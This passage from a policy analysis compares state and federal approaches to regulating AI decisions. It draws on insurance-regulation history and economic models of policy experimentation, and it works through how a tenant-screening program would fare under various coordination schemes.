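A Democratic majority could pass a federal floor in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto one he considered too burdensome. Democrats could refuse to pass the broad preemption he wants. Jung therefore seems right that preemption needs support from both parties. The two sides have come closest to agreement on frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most state rules on hiring, housing and insurance in force. For now, those rules face a greater threat from lawsuits and from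 state legislatures reconsidering them, as happened in Colorado.

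## What the cases show about experimentation and its costs

Defenders of state AI laws often call them experiments in Brandeis's sense. The table applies the four tests for a useful experiment to the rules that states and New York City have tried.

| Rules | Did they differ in a way someone could compare? | Did anyone measure the results? | Did other states learn? | Did the effects stay at home? |
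|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency supervision | Partly; New York went without accreditation for sixteen years | Only national counts of failures | Yes, under threat of a federal takeover | No |
| Agent licences and the product compact | Yes, between members and hold-outs | Filings saved, but not effects on customers | Yes, through common texts | Partly; states rely on one another's vetting |
| Captive reinsurance | Yes | Yes, by economists, years later | Yes, but lenient laws spread first | No |
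| Credit scores | Yes | Yes, for Washington's brief ban | They copied texts but still disagree | Yes |
| Insurers' use of AI | On paper | Hardly; D.C. measured car premiums by race | Yes, about procedure | Mostly |
| AI in health coverage | Yes | No | Yes, by copying texts | Yes, but the rules miss most workers with employer plans |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | No; it never took effect | No | Only from arguments about it | Unknown |
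| Hiring software | Yes | Compliance, but not effects on hiring | Unclear; Illinois and California chose other designs | Mostly |

States have adopted many different rules but done very little to measure their effects. Most of the good evidence comes from outside researchers who used records kept for other purposes. Koijen and Yogo used insurers' filings to the NAIC. Blonz and colleagues used mortgage records and took advantage of a judge's decision that ended Washington's ban on credit scores.

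Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, place policy experiments on a continuum of rigour, which depends partly on how well they control for other explanations of the result. Most of the rules in the table would sit near the bottom, while Washington's ban would rank higher, though not by design.

Widespread copying of a law is also weak evidence that states have learned from its results. More than half the states had adopted the model act on credit scores, or something close to it, before the Federal Trade Commission published its national study. About as many passed some version of South Carolina's captive law, and states could see that the law attracted companies long before anyone had estimated the risk.

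The last column shows that lax financial supervision in one state affects other states, while the effects of a state's rules on decisions about its residents mostly stay within that state.

### Why a state may wait for its neighbours

Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) gave the classic explanation of why states might experiment too little. Politicians who try a new policy bear its cost and risk losing office if it fails, while other states can copy it for free if it works.

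Suppose three states want to know whether a bias test for insurers works. A trial costs 6, and the result is worth 4 to each state. A state that ran the trial alone would lose 2, so none does, even though the result is worth 12 to the three states together. They could split the cost and pay 2 each, but each would prefer to let the other two pay. If those two paid 3 each, they would still gain 1 each, and the third would gain 4 without paying.

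Colorado's draft test for racial disparities in life insurance is a similar case. Colorado would have faced the dispute with the industry, and embarrassment if the test had worked badly, while every other insurance department could have used what Colorado learned.

States have passed many AI laws, though the free-rider theory alone would lead one to expect few. A politician can take credit for a law the day it passes, whatever its later effects. The free-rider problem seems to apply better to measuring those effects, which costs money, takes years and may show that the law failed.

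National governments can run local trials too. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman 2007) cites a survey that found well over a hundred pilot schemes in Britain, a fairly centralised country, in about five years. Officials chose the sites to allow fair comparisons or to see how local conditions mattered. The American government can also limit a trial to a few places, as it has with Medicare's WISeR pilot in six states. Brandeis's argument is therefore stronger against imposing an untested rule on everyone than against federal action in general.

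In Cai and Treisman's model, separate local governments usually experiment too little and a national government too much. National politicians need to win only a majority of districts, so they can put risky trials in the others. Cai and Treisman also point out that preventing experiments whose costs fall on other districts should leave people better off overall. South Carolina's captive law is an experiment of that kind.

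Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, found that free-riding can encourage experiments when several policies are worth trying, because each state learns more by testing one that its neighbour has not. Variety is useful in that case, but states might also choose different policies for a worse reason.

### Harmonising after the trials

Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, examine which policies states choose to test, as well as how many. Their basic model has two states with somewhat different preferences:

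1. Each state chooses a policy, which may suit its own people better than its neighbour's.
2. Each decides whether to pay for a trial that will make the policy more valuable if it succeeds.
3. Both see the results, and each adopts one of the two policies.

A numerical example in the working-paper version, Callander and Harstad (2013), shows the incentives to experiment. Restated in larger units, a trial costs 25 and has a one-in-three chance of producing a benefit worth 100. A state on its own would run the trial because the expected benefit of 33 exceeds the cost.

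Now suppose a neighbour is already running a trial of a policy that would suit both states equally well. A second trial helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which happens two times in nine. The expected gain falls to 22, so the state waits.

The neighbour can prevent this by testing a policy that suits the other state badly. Say that, if both policies worked, the other state would be 30 worse off with its neighbour's than with its own. Its own trial is then also useful when both succeed, because it avoids that loss. The expected gain from the trial rises to nearly 26, so the state runs it.

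Each state therefore has a reason to make its policy less useful to the other, even if this makes the policy slightly worse for its own people. Both would do better to test policies closer to the middle, so that a state whose trial failed could adopt the other's policy with little loss.

A central government can improve matters if both states know it will impose a single policy after the trials. If only one trial succeeds, the government picks that state's policy. If both succeed or both fail, it picks the one closer to what the national median voter wants. A state that runs no trial risks having to adopt its neighbour's failed policy, so it has more reason to try. In the example, a state will run its own trial if its neighbour's policy is about 17 worse for it, instead of 25, so the states no longer need to choose such different policies.

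The benefit of harmonising depends on how likely each trial is to succeed. With two states, harmonising can help if each trial is more likely to fail than succeed and the states' preferences are fairly close, or if a shared rule is very valuable in itself. With many states, at least one trial will probably succeed anyway. The working paper finds that leaving states alone is always better once the number of states reaches 1/p, where p is the chance that a trial succeeds. If fifty states ran trials, harmonising could help only if each trial had less than a 2 per cent chance of success, unless uniformity had large benefits of its own.

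Callander told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that guidance from a "clumsy central government" was "exactly what's needed" to get the most out of state laboratories. His claim goes further than the working paper's result for many states supports.

### How well the model fits insurance and AI

In the model, states can see one another's results, but captive insurers kept their accounts secret, and regulators keep insurers' answers to the AI questionnaire confidential. Colorado's 2024 Act produced no results for other states to observe.

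The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a success. This nearly holds for solvency rules, since nobody wants insurers to run out of money. But two states can accept the same evidence about how credit scores relate to claims and still disagree about whether insurers should use the scores. Third, the model assumes that one state's chance of success does not depend on the other's. Two states testing similar rules on the same developer's hiring program would probably get similar results, so the second trial would teach them less.

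The least convincing idea for these cases is that states deliberately make their policies unhelpful to their neighbours. No state discussed here is known to have chosen a worse rule to stop its neighbours copying it. Washington State evidently took its text on health coverage from California, and New York adopted Colorado's terms for insurers' data. Differences in values and local politics explain the variation more simply.

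The order of events in the model is more useful to Congress. States test policies first, and the national rule then adopts one that worked. The rate laws of the 1940s partly followed this order. The model bills took an approach Kansas had used since 1909, though nobody had shown that it worked. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped state trials before they produced results, with no tested rule to replace them. The FRONTIER Act builds on subjects three states had already regulated, but their laws are too recent to have produced much evidence.

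### Networks that work across states

Tyler and Gerken credit national networks of outside groups with most of the work behind new state policies, and they give Iowa as an example. Republicans won full control of Iowa's government in 2016 and soon changed the law on public-sector unions. The bill drew heavily on a proposal from ALEC. A group linked to a national association of think tanks published briefs supporting the bill, and the Iowa chapter of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian group, ran advertisements and pressed legislators to pledge their votes.

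Insurance rules often spread in a similar way, so when dozens of states have nearly the same law, it may reflect one successful campaign more than each state's separate judgment. A committee of insurers drafted the model rate bills of the 1940s, the industry backed the model act on credit scores, and the life insurers' trade association wrote its own version of Colorado's disparity test.

Networks can also reduce the free-rider problem. An organisation with members in all three states of the earlier example might value the lesson at 12 and so be willing to pay 6 for the trial. Insurers' trade associations did something like this when they funded research on credit scores, and the Federal Trade Commission later used the policy records from that research. But a group that already knows which law it wants has little reason to pay for a trial that might prove it wrong.

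Tyler and Gerken conclude that courts should set ground rules for competition between networks rather than try to protect the states' autonomy. They worry most about one party using federal power to suppress the other's policies in the states. The Justice Department's attack on Colorado's law, which a Democratic governor signed, fits that description, but the wider dispute over AI fits it less well because the administration has also pressed Republicans in Florida and Utah, and Republican states have continued to pass AI laws.

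### Variation as a way to disagree

Rubenstein defends state AI laws without relying mainly on their value as experiments. Americans disagree about what AI policy should aim for, and until they agree, federalism keeps any single institution from settling the question alone. Rubenstein describes three forms this could take:

- **By default:** Congress does little, states fill the gaps and courts settle the conflicts.
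- **By design:** Congress sets national standards, limits what states may do in particular areas, or shares the work with them.
- **Dynamic:** Federal and state governments sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete, and keep revising their rules as the technology changes.

Rubenstein prefers the dynamic form but expects the default one for the foreseeable future. Events since then have mostly followed the default form, with Congress still divided and xAI suing Colorado in federal court.

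The poor record on measurement only slightly weakens this argument. Massachusetts can ban credit scores in car insurance because its residents think them unfair, even if no other state learns anything from the ban. The argument is weaker when a state lets companies put other states' residents at risk, as with captive insurers. It also has little force for workers in self-funded health plans, because state AI rules do not cover them.

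Rubenstein adds that the Constitution does not require regulation to be efficient. Congress can still decide that the states' disagreements are too burdensome, so the size of that burden matters.

### Measuring the cost of many regulators

The most careful estimate is based on risk retention groups, which are insurance companies owned by the similar businesses they cover, such as medical practices that insure one another against malpractice claims. Congress authorised these groups in 1981 and expanded them in 1986 because many companies were struggling to find affordable liability insurance. A group licensed in one state can operate in all the others with little further regulation, whereas an ordinary insurer needs a licence in each state where it operates and must follow that state's rules.

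Tyler Leverty, a finance professor, used this difference in *The Cost of Duplicative Regulation*. He compared 85 ordinary insurers with 147 risk retention groups, all operating in several states, according to the University of Iowa's *UI research* (2012). The ordinary insurers spent an average of about $9 million a year complying with regulations, and the groups spent an average of $2.9 million. Entering a new state cost an ordinary insurer another $74,500.

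Those averages alone do not show the cost of duplication, because many risk retention groups are tiny. In 2010, about half collected less than $5 million in premiums. After adjusting for differences between the two kinds of company, Leverty estimated that regulation by many states raised an insurer's expense ratio (its expenses relative to premiums) by 26 per cent.

Among companies operating in only one state, Leverty found no difference in compliance costs between ordinary insurers and risk retention groups, as Insurance Journal's *The Cost of Duplicate Regulation* (2012) reported. This makes the earlier result more credible, because a gap should have appeared there too if the groups were simply cheaper to run.

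The university announced that consumers pay "as much as 31 percent more for insurance", which is misleading because the estimates concern insurers' expenses. Leverty told Insurance Journal that these make up perhaps 30 or 40 per cent of the premium. Suppose an insurer charges $1,000 and spends $350 of it on expenses. If duplication has raised those expenses by 26 per cent, they would have been about $278 without it, so the customer could save at most $72, or 7 per cent of the premium.

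Leverty measured the costs of state regulation but not its benefits, and was cautious about treating the result as a case for a single regulator. Leverty's main recommendation was to remove repeated work and unnecessary differences between states.

The 26 per cent figure should not be applied to AI laws. Leverty counted licence fees, financial reports, audits and examinations, much of which an insurer must repeat from state to state. Most state AI laws require no licence. A company that sells tenant-scoring software must instead work out which states' laws cover it and prepare different documents for each. That could cost more or less than an insurer's repeated filings.

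### Where the groups obtained their licences

Risk retention groups are another case in which companies may choose their regulator. GAO's *Risk Retention Groups* (2011) counted 249 active groups in 2010. Vermont, South Carolina, the District of Columbia, Nevada, Arizona and Hawaii were home to 206 of them, yet the groups collected about 95 per cent of their premiums outside their home jurisdictions. Vermont alone had 79, and it licensed 82 in the latest count by DRM, the law firm that publishes *Captive Insurance Update*.

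NAIC officials told GAO that the groups tended to choose places with low capital requirements, where regulators saw the groups as a source of revenue. GAO interviewed regulators in eight of the ten leading home jurisdictions. Their minimum capital requirements ranged from $400,000 to $1 million, though most of the regulators could demand more. Two jurisdictions had lowered their minimums since GAO's previous report in 2005. Most of the regulators GAO interviewed thought groups also valued a state's experience with such groups.

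Twenty-two groups failed between 1987 and 2003, and another eight became insolvent by the end of 2010. Congress barred the groups from the states' guaranty funds to give members a reason to charge themselves high enough premiums. As a result, other insurers do not have to cover a failed group's debts, but a patient with a claim against one of its doctors might go unpaid.

In its 2005 report, GAO warned that single-state regulation and wide differences between states had increased the risk of failure, and called for common minimum standards. The NAIC then brought its accreditation standards for supervising the groups closer to those for ordinary insurers.

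A single licence did not end the disputes between states either. Regulators outside a group's home state continued to disagree about what fees they could charge it and which risks it could insure, and courts interpreted the federal law in different ways. Twenty-five years after the law passed, GAO asked Congress to consider clarifying it.

### Estimates for AI

Estimates of what state AI laws cost are much less reliable. In 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, calculated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. S&P Global (2025) reported that CCIA expected the savings to come from cheaper government purchases and from higher tax revenue during an AI productivity boom.

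If half the $600 billion came from taxes, and the government collected 17 cents in tax from each extra dollar of output, the pause would have to add nearly $1.8 trillion to output over ten years. State laws would have to be holding back that much output from AI, and companies would have to speed up once the laws were gone, even though federal discrimination and consumer law would still apply to them.

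The other part assumes that state rules raise the price of software the federal government buys, and that suppliers would pass on the savings without those rules. This is more plausible for general AI models than for a program that helps landlords choose tenants.

Any such estimate also depends on what states would do without a pause. Colorado, for instance, has replaced its 2024 Act with a narrower law, so an estimate that assumed ten years of increasingly strict state laws would now look too high.

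Even an accurate figure would cover only the federal budget. It would leave out what people lose when a program wrongly refuses them a job or medical treatment, and what companies gain from customers' trust. Supporters of state laws have no comparable estimate of the benefits, so nobody can say with confidence whether these laws are worth their cost.

The claim that small firms suffer most has better support. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova find that when several agencies regulate the same business, small firms struggle to absorb the fixed costs, which may drive some out of the industry and leave it more concentrated. The same problem can arise within the federal government, so a national AI law enforced by five agencies might not help a startup much.

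### The optional federal charter

Insurers' complaints about differing state laws once led to a proposal for an optional federal charter. Under it, an insurer could choose a national regulator instead of the states, much as a bank can choose between a state and a national charter.

An article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* made the case for federal insurance regulation. It argued that states hold prices below market levels, and that a state with a lucrative market, such as California, can impose inefficient rules because insurers must accept them to sell there. The large states' refusal to join the product compact gives this argument some support.

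Members of Congress introduced bills for an optional charter in 2006, 2007 and 2009, and none passed. Several obstacles probably contributed. Many large insurers supported the idea, but state regulators, independent agents and many smaller insurers opposed it. The product compact began work in 2007 and addressed part of the life insurers' complaint. The rescue of the insurance group AIG in 2008 shifted attention from the burden of regulation to the danger of having too little. In 2010 Congress created a Federal Insurance Office to monitor the industry, but did not let it license insurers.

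Because the proposed charter was optional, insurers could have left a strict regulator for the other system, which would have given both regulators a reason to be lenient.

Butler and Ribstein (2008), in *A Single-License Approach to Regulating Insurance*, proposed an alternative in which states would still regulate insurers, but a licence from one state would let an insurer operate in all of them, as it does for risk retention groups. Leverty's results suggest that this would have reduced insurers' expenses. But many insurers might then have moved to a few lenient states. Their customers, unlike the members of a risk retention group, can claim on guaranty funds if an insurer fails, so insurers and policyholders in other states would have paid much of the cost when leniency led to a failure.

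## Coordination mechanisms for state AI rules

Every coordination mechanism in insurance, from accreditation to the AI questionnaire, relies on an official in each state who licenses insurers and can inspect their files without first suspecting a violation. These officials coordinate through a permanent association, the NAIC. Landlords and employers generally need no state licence to choose tenants or staff, and nobody routinely inspects how they do it. Lending is a partial exception, because state banking departments license and examine many lenders and have their own association.

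### The bodies that exist

State attorneys general come closest to filling the gap. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) reports that they increasingly apply existing consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws to AI, which matters most in states with no AI law. They have also acted together. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress in September 2026 to regulate AI quickly and preserve states' ability to oversee the industry. Zweifel-Keegan reports that on October 14, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing.

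Both efforts were about the largest AI developers. A landlord whose screening program confuses two people with the same name is a less obvious target, and an attorney general will usually hear of the problem only if someone complains.

The Consortium of Privacy Regulators is the closest thing to a standing coordination body. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *State Regulators Form Bipartisan Consortium to Collaborate on Privacy Issues* (2025) lists eight founding members: the agency and seven attorneys general. Vermont joined in August 2026, bringing the membership to twelve regulators from eleven states, according to CalPrivacy's *State Collaboration Continues Growing as Vermont Joins Consortium of Privacy Regulators* (2026). Members meet regularly, share expertise and coordinate investigations. Loyola University Chicago's *The Shift from Lawmaking to Enforcement* describes joint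 investigative sweeps, though the members' laws still define sensitive data differently and give companies different amounts of time to fix violations.

Outsiders can see only part of this work. *States Hint at Growing Online, AI Enforcement* (Coyer, 2026) reports that enforcers from four member states told a conference in spring 2026 that they had been "very busy" with investigations and non-public enforcement. The recent cases that CalPrivacy lists are about data brokers, opt-outs and the sharing of personal data, and none is about an automated decision.

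State legislators also coordinate through a multistate working group on AI, to which Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, trace Colorado's 2024 Act. The group's draft spread, but only Colorado enacted the broad version, which it then repealed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that states enacted about 9 per cent of the AI bills it tracked that year, and that most of those concerned government use of AI or state investment. Lawmakers were turning from broad frameworks to narrower disclosure rules. ALEC's *Communications and Technology* reports that ALEC adopted four model AI bills of its own in two years, so legislators looking for a common text have competing models.

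The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by the states, drafts common texts for state laws but has not started one on private AI decisions. Its *Drafting Committees* page lists no such project and says that drafting takes at least two years, so if the commission began in 2027, legislatures could not expect a text before 2029. The only AI committee on its *Study Committees* page covers state governments' own use of AI. The commission announced that committee in September 2023, according to the Consumer Data Industry Association, and the committee is still studying whether to draft anything.

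### One screening program in four states

A company might license a tenant-screening program to large landlords in Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and a fourth state that has no AI law or general privacy law. The landlords would run the program on information that applicants supply. If the company compiled reports on applicants itself, federal credit reporting law would cover much of that work, and state privacy laws would largely exempt it.

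Colorado requires the most, with four notices in all. From January 2027, the company must give each landlord a document covering the program's intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and categories of training data, with instructions for monitoring the program and reviewing its results. It must also tell landlords about important updates. The landlord must tell applicants that it uses the program and, after a refusal, explain the program's role.

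Connecticut's 2026 AI law covers employment decisions but not housing decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The state's privacy law fills some of the gap. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year* explains that, where feasible, a rejected applicant can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data behind it. In housing cases, the applicant can also correct the data and have the landlord reconsider. These rights apply only if the applicant asks, so they add a procedure but no automatic notice.

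Texas's AI statute forbids using the program with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws* notes that the statute does not require most private businesses to make disclosures. But the attorney general can demand information after a single complaint, without reasonable suspicion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. In the fourth state, only general law applies, such as the rules on fair housing and deceptive business practices.

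Connecticut also requires an impact assessment for this kind of profiling, a change described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*. The Colorado and Texas privacy laws require a written assessment when profiling could treat people unfairly. All three states generally accept an assessment written for another law if it is similar enough, so one document can satisfy all three even though the states have no joint agency.

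In total, the company must provide four notices and complete one assessment, with no routine filings to any state. It still has to pay someone to work this out, but it does not face four conflicting sets of rules. For this product, the states differ mainly in that one requires notices and the other three do not.

### Who decides, and how each device can fail

| Device | Who decides | What becomes uniform | What may vary | How it fails |
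|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | Congress, then courts or an agency | Minimum duties | Anything stricter | Nobody agrees which laws are stricter |
| Conditional preemption | Congress sets a test and a date; states choose how to pass | Whatever the test measures | Wording and enforcement | The test is easy, or the federal substitute never starts work |
| Accreditation | Other states' regulators | Agencies' powers and methods | Duties beyond the required list | Agencies pass on procedure, or do without it |
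| Compact | A commission of member states | The standards it adopts | Subjects left out, and opt-outs | Big states stay away, or courts limit its powers |
| Shared examination form | A group of regulators | Questions and definitions | All substantive duties | States change the questions or keep the answers secret |
| Home-state licensing | The state the company chooses | One rulebook per company | Rules between states | Companies choose the most lenient state |
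| Two permitted standards | Congress and one privileged state | Two rulebooks | Which one each state uses | Washington withdraws its permission |

After Trahan called for a federal floor in November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised the question of who would decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. The same question would arise with tenant screening. If Congress required a yearly bias test but no explanation of refusals, Colorado's Act would be stricter on explanations and weaker on testing. The landlord would have both duties if the laws were compared duty by duty, but if they were compared as wholes, a judge would have to decide whether an explanation protects people more than a test does.

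Federal law already provides several ways to judge whether a state law is more protective. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can decide whether a state law on electronic payments protects customers better than the federal one. Federal health privacy rules list what makes a state law "more stringent", such as giving patients more access to their own records. A list is safer for AI because an agency's view of which laws protect people may change with the president.

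Authority can also be split by letting states enforce a federal rule they cannot change. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that Congress did this with nutrition labels after manufacturers asked for uniformity and states worried about weak federal enforcement. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) describes a similar arrangement in the June draft on frontier models. State attorneys general could have received the non-public information that developers disclosed, and would have shared enforcement with the federal attorney general. A similar arrangement for tenant screening would give state attorneys general the routine information they now lack.

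Congress allows at most two sets of car emissions standards, the federal one and California's, however many states want stricter rules. California set the first limits in the 1960s, and manufacturers began asking for national standards when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but allowed California to seek a waiver. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but only if they copy them exactly.

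The Clean Air Act also lets California judge whether its own rules, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency can reject that judgment only if it is arbitrary. The agency can still refuse a waiver on other grounds, so the arrangement depends on federal politics. The agency refused a waiver for California's greenhouse gas rules in 2008 and granted it in 2009, then withdrew a later one in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled several newer waivers, and California sued.

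Limiting states to two rulebooks makes sense for cars because building a different car for each state is expensive. Rewording a notice to tenants is cheap, so the limit would be more useful for rules about how developers build and test their AI programs. Congress would also have to choose which state writes the second rulebook. California had an obvious claim on car emissions, but no state has a comparable record of enforcing a general law on consequential AI decisions.

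Conditional preemption for agents' licences treated the states as a group. An AI version could treat each state separately, so that a federal rule would take effect in Texas if Texas did nothing but would not apply in Colorado if Colorado's law qualified. Congress would need to write the federal rule first. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress can bar states from legislating in a field only if it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct.

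A compact on AI decisions could face the same constitutional objection that the insurance compact faced in Colorado. A compact limited to definitions, forms and shared data would conflict with fewer statutes. Accreditation is even less suitable as a first step, because regulators outside insurance conduct few inspections that other states could refuse to accept.

A shared examination form is the easiest coordination mechanism to start with. The privacy consortium could write one, and its members could send the same questions to a company they were investigating together. The form would not give members new powers, though, and Texas does not belong to the consortium.

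### The same program under each device

The next table applies these mechanisms to the tenant-screening company. It assumes a common package of Colorado's four notices, a yearly bias test that doubles as the privacy assessment, and a yearly filing of the results. In this example, Connecticut also requires a separate test of how often the program matches applicants to someone else's records. Texas and the fourth state add no duties unless federal law imposes them.

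Documents count once if the same version works in several states. A filing counts once for each agency that receives it.

| Device | Where the package applies | Notices | Tests | Filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules due in January 2027 | Nowhere in full; Colorado has the notices | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One national rule, as a ceiling | All four states | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Federal floor | All four states | 4 | 2 | 2 |
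| Two permitted standards, with Connecticut writing the second | All four states | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional preemption, state by state | All four states | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Compact | Colorado and Connecticut | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Accreditation | Colorado and Connecticut | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared examination form | Nowhere in full; Colorado has the notices | 4 | 1 | 1, on request |
| Home-state licence from Texas | Nowhere | 0 | 1 | 1, for the licence |

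The row for conditional preemption is based on Colorado and Connecticut copying the federal wording. If each state wrote its own version, the company and its landlords would need up to twelve notices instead of four.

In this example, any substantive national rule would add paperwork, because three of the four states now require so little. The home-state licence removes the notices because it lets Texas decide what landlords must tell applicants in Denver. A company that wants less regulation and one that wants uniform regulation could therefore support very different bills.

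Limiting the number of standards becomes more useful as more states want different ones. If ten more states each required their own extra test, there would be twelve tests under a federal floor, still two under the two-standard limit, and one under a ceiling.

### A design for learning

Legislators would not learn from any of these mechanisms whether explanations, bias tests or human reviews help applicants. To find out, states would have to agree on what to measure while keeping their different requirements.

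States could start with a common record of each rental application. The record would include the screening program's version, its score, the landlord's decision, whether the applicant asked for a review, and whether the review changed the result. Landlords in Colorado will have to keep records for three years anyway. An evaluator could estimate race from names and addresses, as in Colorado's draft test for life insurers, so landlords would not need to ask applicants about it.

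The definition of a covered program should be broad for reporting. New York City's definition was so narrow that researchers could not tell which employers were breaking the law. A landlord could report every decision in which it saw a score, while each state kept its own narrower definition for duties such as explaining a refusal.

States could still choose those duties. Colorado could require explanations, Connecticut could add its test, and Texas could rely on its ban on intentional discrimination. The difficulty is that Texas would also have to report, because without its reports the other states would have little to compare themselves with. Congress could fund or require the reporting without changing the states' other rules.

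Alternatively, states could pass reporting laws that take effect only once enough other states have passed similar ones. Connecticut and Maine took this approach to labeling genetically modified food in 2013 and 2014. Such a law spares a state from having to go first, but neither state's requirement had taken effect when Congress overrode them in 2016.

A simple evaluation would compare changes over time. Say that Colorado landlords refuse Black applicants 10 percentage points more often than white applicants before a new rule, and 7 points more often afterwards. In Texas, with no new rule, the gap falls from 9 points to 8. The estimated effect of Colorado's rule is the difference between the two changes:

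(7 − 10) − (8 − 9) = −2 percentage points

This estimate depends on the assumption that the gap would otherwise have changed in the same way in both states. Washington's ban on credit scores in insurance was easier to judge because researchers had several years of earlier data. Colorado's law starts in January, with no plan to collect such data from landlords. However, the court order delaying enforcement leaves some time to collect it, and the screening company's logs might go back far enough.

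A state could get a more reliable answer by introducing a duty in stages. It might choose half of its large landlords at random to start checking for mistaken identity in January and let the others start a year later. Suppose mistakes now cause 2 per cent of applicants to be refused, and the state wants to detect a fall to 1 per cent. A standard formula gives the number of applications needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm:

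n ≈ 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The required number would be higher, because applicants to the same landlord tend to have similar experiences. If each landlord handled 100 applications and the correlation among those applications was 0.02, each group in the trial would need about 6,900 applications, or 69 landlords. One medium-sized state could run a trial of that size.

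States could also coordinate through regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test systems under relaxed rules. Utah, Texas and Delaware have adopted them, and Connecticut must report by January 2028 on whether several states could recognise one another's sandboxes. But participation is voluntary, and companies with the worst programs have the least reason to apply.

The last element, borrowed from Callander and Harstad's model, is a set date for deciding which duties to harmonise. In 2031, for example, a joint body could review each duty separately and recommend that every state adopt it, that states continue to differ, or that they drop it. Duties that reduce mistakes at low cost would be good candidates for a national rule. The question of whether landlords should consider old evictions at all is more like the dispute over credit scores, which better data did not settle.

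If nobody makes a decision by the deadline, state laws should stay in force, since otherwise opponents could win by stalling. Evidence must also keep coming in until the deadline. Colorado's yearly enforcement reports, for example, will stop after two unless legislators extend them.

### The case for one rule now

Companies can reasonably object to five more years of uncertainty with new reporting requirements added. The FRONTIER Act varies its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A reporting scheme could do the same and exempt small landlords and screening companies, but it would then collect less information about them.

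Delay also carries a political risk. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that preemption tends to succeed after state laws have begun to conflict but before they become entrenched. By 2031, some states might be too attached to their rules to give them up. That is a good argument for acting early on rules for training AI models, but in tenant screening, conflicts have not yet appeared and Congress has no tested rule to impose.

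Applicants have a more serious objection. Someone in the fourth state who loses an apartment in 2027 because of another person's eviction record gains nothing from a study published in 2031. Some duties do not need a trial, such as letting rejected tenants correct false data. Colorado and Connecticut both give tenants that right, and nobody seriously argues that a landlord should be free to rely on the wrong person's record. Congress could make it a national minimum immediately and leave states to experiment with duties whose value is less certain.

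### The fear of weaker rules

Others distrust any plan that ends in harmonisation. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call (2026). The history of food labels supports this fear. Vermont's law on labelling genetically modified food had been in force less than a month when President Obama signed a much weaker national rule that replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that Vermont's rule was poor because experts broadly agreed the food was safe. But Congress could just as easily dilute a good rule.

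Even a common minimum standard can weaken protections, as the NAIC's dividend rule did in some strict states. Industry groups would probably also have more influence over one national decision than over fifty separate ones, especially if companies supplied most of the data.

The design can reduce these risks, but not remove them, by keeping the evaluator independent, publishing its data and making any common duty a floor. A future Congress could ignore the evidence and impose a ceiling, though it can already do that. Published results would at least let opponents show how many wrongly rejected tenants a stronger state rule had helped.
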